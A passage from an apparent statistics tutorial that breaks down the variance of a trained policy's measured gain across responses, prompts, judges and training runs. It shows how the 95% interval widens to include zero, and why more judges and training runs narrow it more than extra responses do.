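- The true gain differs from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging over 200 prompts leaves 20²/200, or 2.0.
- The gain differs from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 2 points, which adds 4.0.
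- Refitting the reward model and retraining the policy changes the gain with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which adds 12.25.

| What could have been different | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1.3 points | 5.4 to 10.6 |
| Responses and prompts | 1.9 points | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| Responses, prompts and judge | 2.8 points | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| Responses, prompts, judge and training run | 4.5 points | −0.8 to 16.8 |

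The first interval is valid only for whether this policy improved on these prompts, as scored by this judge. A company deciding whether to release the policy needs the third interval, because it will release this particular policy to users with other prompts and standards. A researcher recommending the training method needs the fourth interval, which includes zero.

More responses would hardly help the researcher. Collecting ten per prompt instead of five would narrow the last interval to −0.6 to 16.6. Using three judges and four complete training runs, with the same total number of responses, would narrow it to 2.4 to 13.6. In practice it would be wider, because the researcher would have to estimate the variation from those few judges and runs. If all three judges scored longer answers too highly, that shared bias would also shift the whole interval away from the true gain.
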